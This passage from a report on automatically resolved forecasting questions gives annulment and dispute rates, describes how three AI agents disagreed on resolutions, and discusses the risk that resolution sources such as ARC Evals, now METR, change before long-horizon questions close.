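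An expert forecaster checked a random 100 of these and annulled three. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. The estimate is half of Metaculus' rate, but that rate falls within the interval. Other forecasters rated 149 of the questions before they resolved and judged about 8% ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and another 17% trivial or uninteresting.

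Disputes were more common than annulments. Three AI agents resolved every question, and they failed to agree on 131 of the 1,499, or almost 9%. A different model settled these disputes. Two of the three agents had identical instructions but still disagreed with each other 70 times. On the 100 checked questions, the system made four mistakes: two wrong answers and two questions it should have annulled. On their own, the three agents would have annulled nothing, because they tended to accept claims in search results without checking whether the rules allowed those sources.

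These rates would probably be at least as high for questions about AI risk. The 1,499 questions were mostly about regulation, markets, court cases and diplomacy, where official records exist, and they ran for less than three months. Even so, all three annulments came from missing data. A US government shutdown stopped one source from publishing, and the other two had never published the figures needed.

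The sources needed to resolve a question can change in the seven years before it closes in 2030. ARC Evals had already become METR when Rosenberg and colleagues published their study, and their question could still be resolved only because its wording also allowed for "a project with similar objectives".
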